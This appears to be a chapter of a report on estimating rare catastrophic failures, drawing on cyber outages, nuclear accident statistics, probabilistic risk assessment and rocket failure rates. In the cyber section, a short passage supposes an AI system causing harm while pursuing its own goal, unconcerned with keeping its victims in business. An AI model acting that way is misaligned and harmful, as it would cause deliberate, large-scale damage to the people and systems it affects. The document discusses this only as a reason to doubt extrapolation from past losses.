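Companies recovered by rebuilding their systems. The Danish shipping company Maersk reinstalled about 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days, while its staff kept cargo moving by hand. A backup is useful only if the failure can't reach it, and Maersk was lucky that a crucial one survived. The servers that held its directory of users and permissions were copies of one another, and NotPetya destroyed all of them except one in Ghana, which a power cut had taken offline.

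### The CrowdStrike outage

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside the operating system and receives frequent updates. On 19 July 2024, it sent out a file containing bad data. A bug in its checking tool had let the file through, according to CrowdStrike's *Falcon Content Update Preliminary Post Incident Report*. Four earlier files of the same type had worked as expected since March, which was one reason the company trusted the new one.

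The file sent Windows machines into a cycle of crashing and restarting. *The worst IT catastrophe ever* (Doan and Day, 2024) reported that it affected 8.5 million of them, less than 1 percent of all Windows devices. CrowdStrike withdrew the file 78 minutes later, but many machines crashed before they could download a correction. Technicians had to start these in a restricted mode and delete the file by hand. By 29 July, about 99 percent of the usual number of Windows machines running the software were back online, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). Johansmeyer puts the loss at $1.7 billion.

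NotPetya and the CrowdStrike outage both began with an update, which is worrying because updates are the normal way to fix software faults. In the CrowdStrike case, the faulty update left machines in a state where the same update channel couldn't reach them to deliver a fix.

People could repair the damage because the hardware was intact, clean copies of the software existed elsewhere, and the technicians could work without the broken machines. Both failures also spared most of the world's computers. Machines running Linux or macOS, for instance, never used the faulty CrowdStrike file. Nothing actively interfered with the repairs, so a machine stayed fixed once a technician had deleted the file.

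Johansmeyer (2024), in *Why Natural Catastrophes Will Always Be Worse than Cyber Catastrophes*, argues that the reversibility of cyber damage has limited losses. A 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid left 230,000 people without electricity for up to six hours. Hurricane Ida left 1.1 million people in Louisiana without power for more than a week, because crews had to replace more than 22,000 power poles. Reversibility explains past losses well, but the limit would not hold for an attack that destroyed equipment on a large scale. It also doesn't apply to stolen secrets, since the thief still has the data after a database is restored from backup.

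### A flaw in shared cryptography

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and had always existed. The companies told the American government first and are withholding their methods. They say there is no immediate threat to the public.

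A great many systems rely on the same cryptography, so a serious flaw in it could affect far more machines than one company's bad update. This flaw was discovered before any known harm, and people have time to replace what it affects. Anthropic and OpenAI have moved the deadline for doing so in their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027.

Having that time is partly luck. Replacement standards already exist because cryptographers were worried about quantum computers, and the new standards use different mathematics that does not have these weaknesses. The software developer Willison (2026) had noted in a July post that the internet was already partway through switching to them, which made it a very good time for AI to become skilled at breaking codes. If the same discovery had come twenty years earlier, no tested substitute would have been ready.

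The case is good evidence that people can find a dangerous flaw without waiting for an accident. Researchers can attack a cipher on their own computers without hurting anyone, and the joint statement defends such testing as the way to establish trust in cryptographic systems. But there had been little sign of these weaknesses during years of apparently safe use. The repair will also be incomplete, because anyone who has already recorded encrypted messages may be able to read them later, whatever the messages' owners do now.

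### From ordinary faults to a global failure

The 24 events on Johansmeyer's list together cost only a little more than the $320 billion that natural disasters cost in 2024 alone. Johansmeyer concludes from records like this that the most extreme scenarios are not credible, including one from the insurance market Lloyd's of London in which a cyberattack costs $3.5 trillion over five years. This inference is reasonable if future attackers resemble past ones.

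Past cyberattacks may not show how large future losses could be. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) points out that most past attackers wanted money, and a thief has little reason to destroy the financial system that makes theft profitable. The paper models a mixture of profit-seekers, who cause limited losses, and rare attackers who want to do maximum harm. Suppose that one attack in 1,000 is destructive and costs $100 billion, while the others never cost more than $1 billion. The average loss in the worst 0.1 percent of cases is then $100 billion, however the smaller losses are distributed. An insurer could not estimate that figure from data on thefts, even thousands of them.

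More data on thefts would not correct the bias, because it comes from the attackers' incentives rather than a small sample. An AI system that caused harm while pursuing its own goal might not share the thieves' interest in keeping their victims in business. This is a reason to distrust extrapolations from past losses, but the argument is theoretical and doesn't establish how common destructive attackers are, so it doesn't support any particular higher estimate.

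Wheatley and colleagues wrote in 2019 that no cyberattack had yet cost more than 1 percent of a region's economic output, and called the frequency of such events deeply uncertain. Even a loss of that size would be recoverable. The software record contains no irrecoverable global failures, and there is no agreed measure of exposure, so the record cannot be used to estimate how often such failures would occur.

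A forecaster who expects AI to fail as software does should expect many ordinary faults and an occasional loss in the billions. Someone this pessimistic about AI's reliability could still think an irrecoverable failure either very unlikely or quite likely, depending on whether they expect the worst AI failures to leave intact the backups, working machines and people that every recovery so far has needed.

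## Nuclear power: fewer accidents, but the worst did not shrink

A nuclear reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down because radioactive material in the fuel continues to decay. If the cooling fails for long enough, the fuel overheats and melts, which engineers call core damage or a core melt. Most core melts have done little harm outside the plant, but the worst have spread radioactive material across whole regions. The best-known core melts happened at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania (1979), Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine (1986) and Fukushima Daiichi in Japan (2011), where an earthquake and a tsunami disabled the cooling of three reactors.

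The nuclear industry has learned from its accidents, much as aviation has. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) gives several examples. After operators lost control of a small experimental reactor in Idaho in the 1950s, designers had to ensure that a rise in power would tend to damp itself. The Windscale accident in England in 1957 led to the principle of putting several barriers between the fuel and the outside world. Three Mile Island led to full-scale control-room simulators.

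Changes like these could reduce the frequency of accidents, their severity, or both. The distinction matters less in aviation, because the number of seats on an aircraft limits how many passengers a crash can kill. A reactor accident has no such obvious limit, so a forecaster needs to track frequency and severity separately.

### Two studies of accident losses

Didier Sornette worked on both of the main statistical studies, as well as the data-breach studies described earlier. The first, *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2013), by Sornette, Maillart and Kröger, used a list of 99 events that the energy researcher Benjamin Sovacool had compiled. Each event had killed someone or caused more than $50,000 in property damage. The list gives severity in money, so fires, leaks and meltdowns can be compared.

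Sornette and colleagues report that incidents became about 70 percent less frequent after Chernobyl. Their yearly counts suggest a smaller fall of around 40 percent, from 3.6 incidents a year before Chernobyl to slightly more than 2 after it. The fall per reactor would be larger, because more reactors were running later. The researchers found no statistically significant difference in the sizes of losses between three periods, which ended with Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and 2011. Losses followed a power law with an exponent of about 0.7 throughout. As with data breaches, a smaller exponent means a heavier tail. They concluded that new safety measures had prevented many events from starting, but had not made the remaining ones less likely to grow very large.

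Wheatley and colleagues expanded the list to 174 events between 1946 and 2014. To compare sizes, they used only losses of at least $20 million in 2013 dollars, because smaller events often go unreported. They found that accidents had become less frequent, with a sharp drop after Chernobyl. Severity also changed around 1980. The median loss fell from $283 million to $77 million, but the tail of the loss distribution became much heavier. Fukushima accounts for nearly 60 percent of the damage in their data.

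| | Sornette and colleagues | Wheatley and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Events | 99 | 174 |
| Frequency | About 70 percent lower after Chernobyl | Lower than in the 1970s, and roughly stable since Chernobyl at 2 or 3 per 1,000 reactor-years |
| Tail of the losses | Exponent of about 0.7 in every period | Thin before 1980, exponent of about 0.55 afterwards |

The two studies disagree about whether the tail changed. The second has more data, but its result is less certain than it looks. Wheatley and colleagues noticed a change on a plot of the losses and then tested for one at that date, which makes a significant result more likely. They compared 44 losses from before 1980 with 59 from after, using a test that responds mostly to differences in the middle of two distributions, so it may have detected the fall in the median more than any change in the tail. They also suggest that plants reported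 more of their smaller accidents after Three Mile Island, which would lower the median even if the reactors were no different.

The first study has the opposite weakness, because it splits 99 events into three groups, leaving so few large ones in each that a real change in the tail could easily go unnoticed. The studies also share an author and much of their data, so neither is an independent check on the other. Still, neither found that the worst accidents had become smaller.

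### What a heavy tail does to a falling accident rate

Under the same power-law formula as for data breaches, about 1 in 126 events is more than 1,000 times the threshold if the exponent is 0.7, and about 1 in 45 if it is 0.55.

In a hypothetical case, the number of events falls by 70 percent while the exponent moves from 0.7 to 0.55. The 70 percent figure comes from the first study and the exponents come from both, but neither study found exactly this change.

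| Size of loss, compared with the threshold | Share of events at exponent 0.7 | Share at exponent 0.55 | Change in how often such losses occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10 times | 1 in 5 | 1 in 3.5 | −58% |
| Over 100 times | 1 in 25 | 1 in 13 | −40% |
| Over 1,000 times | 1 in 126 | 1 in 45 | −15% |
| Over 10,000 times | 1 in 631 | 1 in 158 | +19% |

If the earlier period had 1,260 events, about 10 would be thousandfold losses. A later period of the same length would have only 378 events, but 8 or 9 would still be that large. With a threshold of $20 million, a thousandfold loss is $20 billion. By Wheatley and colleagues' figures, Fukushima cost roughly $165 billion, more than 8,000 times the threshold. In this example, accidents as costly as Fukushima would become slightly more common even though the total number of accidents fell by more than two-thirds.

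The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. If the number of events fell by only 40 percent, thousandfold losses would become about 70 percent more common. If the exponent stayed at 0.7, as Sornette and colleagues found, losses of every size would become 70 percent rarer. A falling accident count therefore implies that catastrophes have become rarer only if the tail has not become heavier, and the tail has the least data.

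An exponent below 1 also makes the average loss mathematically infinite. Any finite estimate of it therefore depends on the largest loss the analyst considers possible. Wheatley and colleagues put the expected loss from the world's reactors at about $1.5 billion a year if nothing can be worse than Fukushima, and at about $5.5 billion if an accident could be ten times as costly. More data on small accidents would not show which limit is right.

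The largest accidents may not follow the same distribution as the rest. When Wheatley and colleagues ranked accidents by the radioactivity released, the top four (Chernobyl, Fukushima, Three Mile Island and Kyshtym in the Soviet Union) were far larger than the power law for the others would predict. They call such outliers "dragon kings" and suggest that, past a certain point, an accident runs out of control. If so, extrapolating from small accidents would underestimate the large ones.

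The evidence for this is weak. The analysis used only 15 releases, and *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (Wheatley and Sornette, 2015) warns that tests for outliers depend heavily on choosing the right curve for the ordinary events. Three Mile Island also fits poorly in the group, since Sornette and colleagues describe its release as small.

### How a small accident grows

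Sornette and colleagues offer a simple model of how accident frequency and severity can change independently. An accident starts with some initial damage. At each level of severity, it either stops or, with a fixed probability, moves up to the next level, where it adds more damage than it did at the previous one.

Fukushima had at least one such step. Operators failed to vent Unit 2's containment vessel, the structure meant to hold in radioactive material. *Resilient design in nuclear energy* (Ayoub, Wainwright and colleagues, 2024) attributes the accident's largest release to this failure.

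In the model, preventing initial events makes accidents of every size rarer by the same proportion. The shape of the tail depends instead on the probability that an accident moves up a level and the factor by which the added damage grows with each level. Sornette and colleagues first fitted the model to the losses that safety analysts had predicted, and got a probability of 0.90 and a growth factor of 1.05. When they fitted it to actual losses, they got 0.95 and 1.10.

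These small differences compound with each level. With the first pair of numbers, about 1 accident in 194 reaches the 50th level, and by then it has done about 220 times the initial damage. With the second pair, 1 in 13 gets that far and does about 1,280 times the initial damage.

The levels in the model are steps on a scale of severity and don't correspond to particular barriers in a plant. A model with two adjustable numbers can fit many curves, so the good fit is not strong evidence that accidents develop this way. But the model does show how slightly misjudging how likely one failure is to lead to another can cause a large error about the worst accidents.

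### Predicted and observed core melts

The predictions came from probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates the chance of an accident from the failure probabilities of a plant's parts. Analysts list the events that could start an accident, such as a burst pipe. For each one, they draw a tree of what could happen next, which splits wherever a safety system might work or fail. They multiply the probabilities along each path, then add the results for the paths that end in core damage. NASA has used the same method to estimate in retrospect how risky the early Space Shuttle flights were.

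For example, the American data used in *Generic and adaptive probabilistic safety assessment models* (Ayoub, Kröger and Sornette, 2021) imply that a plant loses outside power about once in 32 reactor-years. Suppose the backup generators then fail 1 time in 1,000, and in 1 of 10 such cases nobody restores power before the fuel overheats. This branch would lead to core damage about once in 320,000 reactor-years. An analyst can calculate this without having seen a core melt. But the multiplication is only correct if each probability accounts for what has already gone wrong. At Fukushima, the earthquake cut the outside power, and the tsunami that followed flooded most of the backup generators.

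Sornette and colleagues compared such estimates with experience. Assessments of light-water reactors, the most common type, usually put the chance of core damage between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. The world has had three to five core-damage events in 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years, depending on whether the three Fukushima reactors count as one event or three. Even the highest estimate implies only about one. For large releases of radioactivity, the corresponding figures are about 0.1 expected and two to four observed.

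Chance could explain some of this gap. If the true rate of core damage were 1 in 10,000, the probability of three or more events over that much exposure would be between 8 and 19 percent. If the rate were 1 in 100,000, the probability would be at most about 1 in 2,000. The record is therefore strong evidence against the optimistic end of the range for the world's reactors, but only weak evidence against the pessimistic end.

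Rose and Sweeting (2018), in *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects*, reach a similar result. They count four core melts in 14,766 reactor-years of commercial power generation, or about one per 3,700 reactor-years. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from one per 1,442 to one per 13,548, which includes one per 10,000.

Specialists in risk assessment reply that critics ignore the limited scope of the estimates. Many assessments cover only normal operation, or only faults that begin inside the plant, and the Fukushima accident began outside it. This is a fair defence of the method, but it means that the published number was not an estimate of the total risk, and anyone who used it as one would have been too confident.

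The reactors also differ. Chernobyl was not a light-water reactor, so an assessment of an American plant did not apply to it. Some experts argue that statistics on past accidents are useless because every reactor is unique and the industry changes its plants after each accident. Wheatley and colleagues answer that insurers face the same problem, because people and companies also learn from their accidents, but still find stable patterns in claims. That is true, but insurers usually have far more claims to study than there have been core melts.

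The data on losses are weaker still. Sornette and colleagues themselves say that Sovacool's list isn't reliable enough to support policy recommendations. It includes 54 accidents in the United States, while the pattern in other countries would predict about 15. Rose and Sweeting could not tell whether American reactors had more accidents or people there recorded more of them. Sornette and colleagues found that losses above $1 billion were about 100 times as frequent as predicted, but the predicted curve dates from the 1970s.

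### Estimates that allow for learning

A single rate for the whole period treats the reactors of 1960 and 2011 as equally safe. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2012) tried several alternatives in *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?* They counted ten core melts since 1959, including partial melts and accidents in experimental reactors, and treated Fukushima as one event. They then estimated the probability of a core melt per reactor-year in four ways, first with data up to 2010 and then with data up to 2011.

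| Assumption | Estimate before Fukushima | Estimate after Fukushima |
|---|---|---|
| The rate never changes | 1 in 1,600 | 1 in 1,500 |
| The rate never changes, and a 1990 American risk assessment also counts as evidence | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 2,300 |
| The rate declines steadily over time | 1 in 103,000 | 1 in 31,000 |
| Recent years count for more than distant ones | 1 in 23,000 | 1 in 510 |

The estimates after Fukushima differ by a factor of about 60, although all of them use the same ten accidents. Fukushima barely changes the first two, because one more accident makes little difference to a record of more than 14,000 reactor-years. The last estimate rises 44-fold, though the paper's abstract describes the increase as tenfold.

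Escobar Rangel and Lévêque prefer the last method. They expect the risk in one year to resemble the risk in the years just before it, because reactors operate for decades and safety improvements spread slowly. A statistical test supported this assumption. As a forecast, though, 1 in 510 per reactor per year is implausibly high. Across 433 reactors, it implies about 0.85 core melts a year, but only ten occurred in the previous half-century. The steadily declining rate, by contrast, seems too low. In 2010, it would have put the chance of a core melt anywhere in the world during the next year at about 0.4 percent.

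Rose and Sweeting looked for learning in all the power-generation accidents on Sovacool's list. They estimate that the accident rate fell from 0.010 per reactor-year in 1963 to 0.004 in 2010, while the world's accumulated experience grew from 96 to 14,704 reactor-years. In the learning-curve formula, this corresponds to a b of about 0.18, so the accident rate fell by about 12 percent with each doubling of experience. This is slower than in industrial reliability tests, where b is typically 0.3 to 0.6.

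A second list, from The Guardian, included 16 relevant events and showed no clear evidence of learning, but it is too short to rule learning out. Four core melts are also too few to show whether core melts became rarer, so most of the evidence that the industry learned comes from much milder accidents.

### Measuring how close an event came to core damage

Near misses can add to this scarce evidence if analysts can tell how close each one came to an accident. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a program that calculates how likely each precursor was to end in core damage. In 1978 a review committee recommended analysing such events, and the NRC set up the program after the Three Mile Island accident.

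NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains the procedure, which works roughly as follows.

1. Plant operators report equipment failures and unplanned shutdowns to the NRC.
2. Reviewers screen out about 85 percent of the reports as unimportant.
3. For the rest, analysts adjust a risk assessment model of the plant to match the event. Equipment that failed gets a failure probability of 1, while equipment that worked keeps its usual chance of failing.
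4. They recalculate the probability of core damage. An event generally counts as a precursor if the result is at least 1 in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000.

On 24 September 1977, a false signal at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio closed a valve that fed water to a steam generator, which carries heat away from the reactor. A relief valve on the reactor's cooling system opened nine times and then stuck open, so coolant could escape. The core was not damaged. Damage would have required another failure, such as the operators not noticing the open valve or the emergency cooling not working. The NRC puts the probability that the event would have led to core damage at 1 in 1,000.

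Eighteen months later, a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island. The operators misunderstood the problem and reduced the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted. The Davis-Besse figure couldn't have warned them, because analysts calculated it later, once the program existed. But the Davis-Besse event shows that part of the path to the accident was visible beforehand.

Two other events in the 1970s came much closer to core damage. In 1975, an engineer checking for air leaks with a candle at Browns Ferry in Alabama started a fire that disabled all of one reactor's emergency core cooling. In 1978, faulty instruments at Rancho Seco in California misled the operators, and a steam generator boiled dry. The NRC puts the chance of core damage at 40 percent for the first event and 30 percent for the second. If both estimates are right, there was a 58 percent chance that at least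 one of the two would end in core damage, yet neither event adds to a count of core melts.

Each precursor has its own probability of core damage, so analysts can add up the risk instead of just counting events. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024, the fewest in any ten-year period since the program began, but the total risk showed no significant trend over the decade. Two of the precursors account for about 65 percent of that total. A more ordinary one was a loss of outside power at the South Texas plant in July 2024, after which the backup generators started. Its probability of core damage was 4 in a million, so it would take 250 such events to equal the risk from the 1977 event at Davis-Besse.

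The airline incident counts that Barnett and Wang used had no such weighting. A damaged wingtip and a near-collision each added one to the total, which may partly explain why those counts did not track death risk.

The NRC's method works only if the model already contains a path from the event to core damage. If a fault could cause a meltdown in a way that no one has thought of, the calculation gives it no weight, and reviewers may discard the report at the start. The models can also omit known hazards. The NRC finished adding earthquakes to its plant models only in 2017 and added high winds in 2020. Most models still leave out floods and fires that start inside the plant, like the fire at Browns Ferry, so analysts have to assess those risks separately. If risk assessments underestimate how often one failure leads to another, as the cascade model suggests, the precursor figures will also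 be too low.

Analysts can estimate the probability of a path to an accident before it has ever caused one. In 1975, four years before Three Mile Island, the first major American risk assessment put the chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. Its analysts could do this because they knew how a reactor loses its cooling and had failure records for equipment such as pumps and valves. To calculate in the same way how close an AI incident came to catastrophe, analysts would first have to describe the steps between the two and estimate the probability of each.

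## Spaceflight: how often first attempts fail

A new rocket has no accident record, so engineers have to estimate its chance of failing from the early flights of other rockets. These flights are unusually well documented because launches are public and expensive, and it is usually clear within minutes whether one has failed. Few other technologies offer such direct measurements of the starting failure rate. That rate matters most when a single failure would end the enterprise.

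### Counting early failures

Cross and Vesely (2018), in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, counted failures on the first two flights of American rockets between 1980 and 2017. They included completely new designs and old ones with a major change, such as a new engine, but left out developers with fewer than five successful launches. They found 15 failures in 151 flights, about 1 in 10, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 1 in 16 to 1 in 7.

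Two other counts are much higher. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, by Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, covers 19 rocket families from around the world that first flew between 1957 and 1998. Seradata's *Analysis and Data* (2013) covers only brand-new rockets that first flew in 1990 or later.

| Count | Flights included | Failures | Share |
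|---|---|---|---|
| Cross and Vesely | First and second | 15 of 151 | 10% |
| Benjamin and colleagues | First five | 21 of 75 | 28% |
| Seradata | First | 11 of 22 | 50% |
| Seradata | Second | 6 of 20 | 30% |
| Seradata | Fifth | 1 of 12 | 8% |

The rate for first flights is therefore anywhere from 10 to 50 percent, depending on the reference class. The choice came up in March 2026, when NASA was preparing Artemis II, which would carry four astronauts around the Moon. John Honeycutt, who chaired the mission's management team, told reporters that new rockets succeed only half the time, but that NASA was "in a much better position than that" (Scientific American's *NASA says teams are ‘go’ for fresh Artemis II moon launch attempt*). He had some grounds for saying so, because the rocket had already flown once and its main engines came from the Space Shuttle. His colleague Lori Glaze declined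 to give any number, according to *How risky is the Artemis 2 astronaut launch to the moon?*

### Ten flights without a loss

Cross and Vesely also estimated the risk of failure for a hypothetical new rocket with two stages, three main engines, two solid boosters and two upper-stage engines. They started with the failure rate of each kind of part on early flights. Upper-stage engines, for instance, had failed 3 times in 148. Combining these rates gave a 0.134 chance of failure on the first flight, or about 1 in 7.5. They then estimated how this chance would fall if every flight succeeded.

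The chance of completing several flights without a loss is the product of each flight's chance of success. For the first two flights, it is 0.866 × 0.930, or about 81 percent.

| Flight | Chance of failure, if all earlier flights succeeded | Chance of no loss up to and including this flight |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.134 | 87% |
| 2nd | 0.070 | 81% |
| 3rd | 0.048 | 77% |
| 5th | 0.029 | 72% |
| 10th | 0.015 | 65% |
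| 11th | 0.013 | 64% |

By the eleventh flight the risk of loss is about 1 in 75, a tenth of what it was on the first. A rocket that had that risk from the start would have an 87 percent chance of completing ten flights without a loss, compared with 65 percent for a new rocket. If one loss ended a programme, about a third of programmes would end before the eleventh flight, and more than half of those would end on the first two flights. Faster learning would help only a little, because even if the risk dropped to zero after the second flight, a fifth of programmes would already have ended.

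### Why the estimate falls

The figures in the table are for a rocket that has not failed, so the engineers have had no failure to investigate. They may still learn from a successful flight, for example by finding a worn part. But the estimated chance of failure would fall even if they learned nothing, because success is evidence that the rocket was sound to begin with.

Suppose that 10 of 100 new designs have a flaw that will certainly destroy them on their first flight, and the other 90 have a 1 in 100 chance of failing on any flight. About 11 percent of first flights will fail, but only 1 percent of second flights by the survivors. The failure rate falls by more than nine-tenths without any improvement to the rockets.

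Cross and Vesely's figures look much like this kind of sorting. They almost exactly match a standard Bayesian formula for updating an estimate after a run of successes, and that formula does not require the rocket to change.

Seradata's list of individual rockets shows the same pattern. One of ten rockets that flew again after a successful first flight failed on the second, compared with five of ten that flew again after a failed first flight. Those five developers evidently hadn't learned enough from the first failure. With so few flights, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in seven, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

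Benjamin and colleagues found much slower improvement when they followed individual rocket families through both failures and successes. In the American Atlas and Delta, the Soviet Soyuz and the Space Shuttle, the risk of failure took about 40 flights to halve. If a rocket had a 13.4 percent chance of failing on its first flight and improved at that pace, it would have about a 27 percent chance of completing its first ten flights without a failure.

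The 65 percent figure is therefore an average over sound and flawed rockets. The people running a programme can't be sure whether their rocket is sound, and the easiest way to find out is to fly it.

### What NASA thought the Shuttle's risk was

The Space Shuttle first flew in April 1981, with two astronauts on board. It completed 24 flights without losing a crew. On the 25th, in January 1986, hot gas leaked past a rubber O-ring in one of Challenger's solid boosters, and the resulting breakup killed all seven people aboard.

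The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he reported that NASA's working engineers put the risk of losing a Shuttle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. He pointed out that if the managers were right, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

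NASA later estimated the risk of earlier Shuttle flights by applying a probabilistic risk assessment, built after both Shuttle disasters, to the vehicle as it was at the time. *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman, 2011) quotes a Florida Today report that puts the risk at 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next sixteen. Benjamin and colleagues put the risk for the first flight slightly lower, at 1 in 12.

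The Shuttle programme's manager, John Shannon, told the newspaper that "there was no way to know at the time". Nobody could have known the exact number, but some people had come much closer than the managers. In 1983, an outside firm that relied more on data from earlier experience put the risk at about 1 in 35. The year before, another firm had used engineering judgment and put it between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000.

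The reconstruction doesn't show the smooth decline of a learning curve. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, found that the risk barely improved over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with its main causes, and then fell in steps after major events. Benjamin and colleagues give the size of the largest steps:

- The redesign after the Challenger disaster cut the risk by about 40 percent, from roughly 1 in 10 to 1 in 17.
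- In the late 1990s, NASA had to stop using Freon to apply the insulating foam on the fuel tank. More pieces of foam then broke off and struck the Shuttle, which raised the risk by about 80 percent.
- In 2003 the Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth because foam had punctured its wing during launch. The changes that followed cut the risk by about 35 percent.

By the end of the programme the risk was about 1 in 90. Most of the large improvements came after someone died, so a programme that could not continue after a loss would have stayed at its initial, highest level of risk for as long as it lasted.

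The Shuttle also shows the danger of reading too much into early successes. After ten successes, Cross and Vesely's table would have put the risk at about 1 in 75, while the reconstruction puts it at 1 in 10. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the table covers only the ascent and the reconstruction covers the whole flight, but the causes of both Shuttle disasters arose during ascent.

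### What 24 successes could show

A record with no failures still limits how high the risk can be. If the risk per flight is p, and it is the same on every flight, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest risk that is compatible with the record at 95 percent confidence, an analyst sets this chance equal to 5 percent and solves for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After 24 flights without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound p on the risk of failure per flight is 0.117, or about 1 in 8.5. If the true risk were any higher, 24 straight successes would have had less than a 5 percent chance. For longer records of n flights without a failure, the bound is close to 3/n.

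| Successes with no failure | Highest risk not excluded at 95 percent confidence |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 10 | 1 in 4 |
| 24 | 1 in 8.5 |
| 100 | 1 in 34 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 334 |

The Artemis rocket's record now matches the first row. It launched its second mission on 1 April 2026 (The Planetary Society's *What's keeping the Artemis astronauts safe?*), and the Orion capsule brought all four astronauts home (NASA, 2026). Two successes rule out only very high failure rates. To support the Shuttle managers' estimated loss rate of 1 in 100,000 from flight records alone, NASA would have needed about 300,000 flights without a loss, or one a day for about 820 years.

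The 24 successes were barely compatible with the reconstructed risk. If the risk of failure was 1 in 9 on each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 on each of the next fifteen, the chance that all 24 would succeed was (8/9)⁹ × (9/10)¹⁵, or about 7 percent. Either NASA was lucky or the reconstructed risk is too high.

Comparing the different estimates helps to judge between these explanations.

| Risk per flight | Chance of 24 successes | Chance of 24 successes and then a loss |
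|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 (managers) | 99.98% | 0.001% |
| 1 in 100 (engineers) | 79% | 0.79% |
| 1 in 25 | 38% | 1.5% |
| 1 in 9, then 1 in 10 (reconstruction) | 7% | 0.71% |

The 24 successful flights before the Challenger disaster were about eleven times as likely under the engineers' figure as under the reconstructed one. They provided little evidence for choosing between the engineers' figure and the managers', because both made 24 successes likely. The loss of Challenger on the 25th flight made the managers' figure almost untenable, but the engineers' figure and the reconstruction then fitted the record about equally well. A risk of 1 in 25 fits those 25 flights better than either.

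The case for the reconstruction therefore rests on NASA's model of the Shuttle, not on the count of losses. The model's builders knew what had caused both disasters, and people who know how an accident happened may overestimate how likely it was. But the run of 24 flights without a loss looks unlikely partly because it stops just before the disaster. The reconstruction implies an average of 2.6 losses in the first 25 flights and about a 25 percent chance of one or none, so moderate luck would explain the single loss. The true risk could well have been between 1 in 10 and 1 in 25, which would still be thousands of times the managers' estimate.

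The successes may also have made NASA less careful. Benjamin and colleagues say NASA underestimated both dangers largely because earlier successes had made it overconfident. They also cite Starbuck and Milliken's argument that 24 successful flights gave NASA the confidence to keep fine-tuning the Shuttle's design until it broke.

### Unknown and underappreciated risks

Both disasters began with dangers that NASA engineers already knew about, O-ring failure in the cold and foam damage to the Shuttle. Benjamin and colleagues call such risks underappreciated, meaning that people have identified them but underestimate their probability or consequences. A probabilistic risk assessment gives underappreciated risks too little weight and omits unknown risks, which nobody has identified.

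NASA's engineers listed every part whose failure could destroy the Shuttle or kill the crew, and managers had to approve a written reason for flying with each one. The National Research Council's *Post-Challenger Evaluation of Space Shuttle Risk Assessment and Management* (1988) found that these reasons served to justify the existing design, and that NASA put little effort into finding ways to remove the dangers. The methods were also largely qualitative, so the list could show that a failure would be fatal without showing whether it was likely.

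Benjamin and colleagues estimated how much these blind spots matter by replacing the booster and foam risks in NASA's reconstruction with the much lower values analysts would have assigned without the two disasters. Just before the Challenger flight, the reconstructed risk was about five times what a detailed assessment would have given, so a real risk of 1 in 10 would have been assessed as around 1 in 50. By the 87th flight, the factor was about three. They found a similar gap, of four to ten times, between predicted and observed core melts in nuclear reactors.

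They propose that engineers allow for the gap with a safety margin, much as they add a reserve to a budget. The analyst picks a margin ratio, which is the estimated risk from unknown and underappreciated causes divided by the risk from known ones. To meet a safety limit, the calculated risk has to satisfy:

calculated risk ≤ safety limit / (1 + margin ratio)

| Margin ratio | Kind of system | Main example |
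|---|---|---|
| 0 | At least 125 uses, and the risk has levelled off | Several rockets after 125 flights |
| About 1 | Little new technology, little time pressure, safety comes first | Delta |
| About 2 | Moderate time pressure, or new technology under a management that puts safety first | Atlas |
| About 4 | New technology, significant time pressure, cost or schedule at least as important as safety | Space Shuttle |
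| Up to 9 | Extreme time pressure, technology well beyond existing knowledge | Soyuz |

NASA's safety limit for the first two Artemis Moon landings is a 1 in 30 chance of losing the crew over the whole mission, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA inspector general assesses agency’s management of moon lander risk*. With a margin ratio of 4, the risk that analysts calculate would have to be below 1 in 150 to meet this limit.

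The ratios are rough because most rows in the table rest mainly on a single rocket, and people judged the management conditions after they knew how each rocket had performed. The estimates of early failure rates also vary a lot with the method of calculation, as Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge. The evidence supports correcting the calculated risk of a new rocket upward, because the true risk has usually been higher, but it gives much weaker support for any particular size of correction.

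### Lowering the risk before the first flight

Good evidence that a part works can justify a first-flight risk estimate below the historical failure rate. Cross and Vesely allow an analyst to treat such a part as if it had already flown several times. In their example, they credit the solid boosters, the upper-stage engines and some of the steering equipment with five flights, which lowers the rocket's estimated first-flight risk from 0.134 to 0.089, or by about a third.

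Cross and Vesely give that credit only for parts that had flown on other rockets, not for the new main engines, the flight software or the systems that separate the stages. They say a programme that found and fixed every hidden defect before launch could, in principle, start at the mature rate of 1 in 75. But they warn that new technology may fail in ways that no earlier rocket has.

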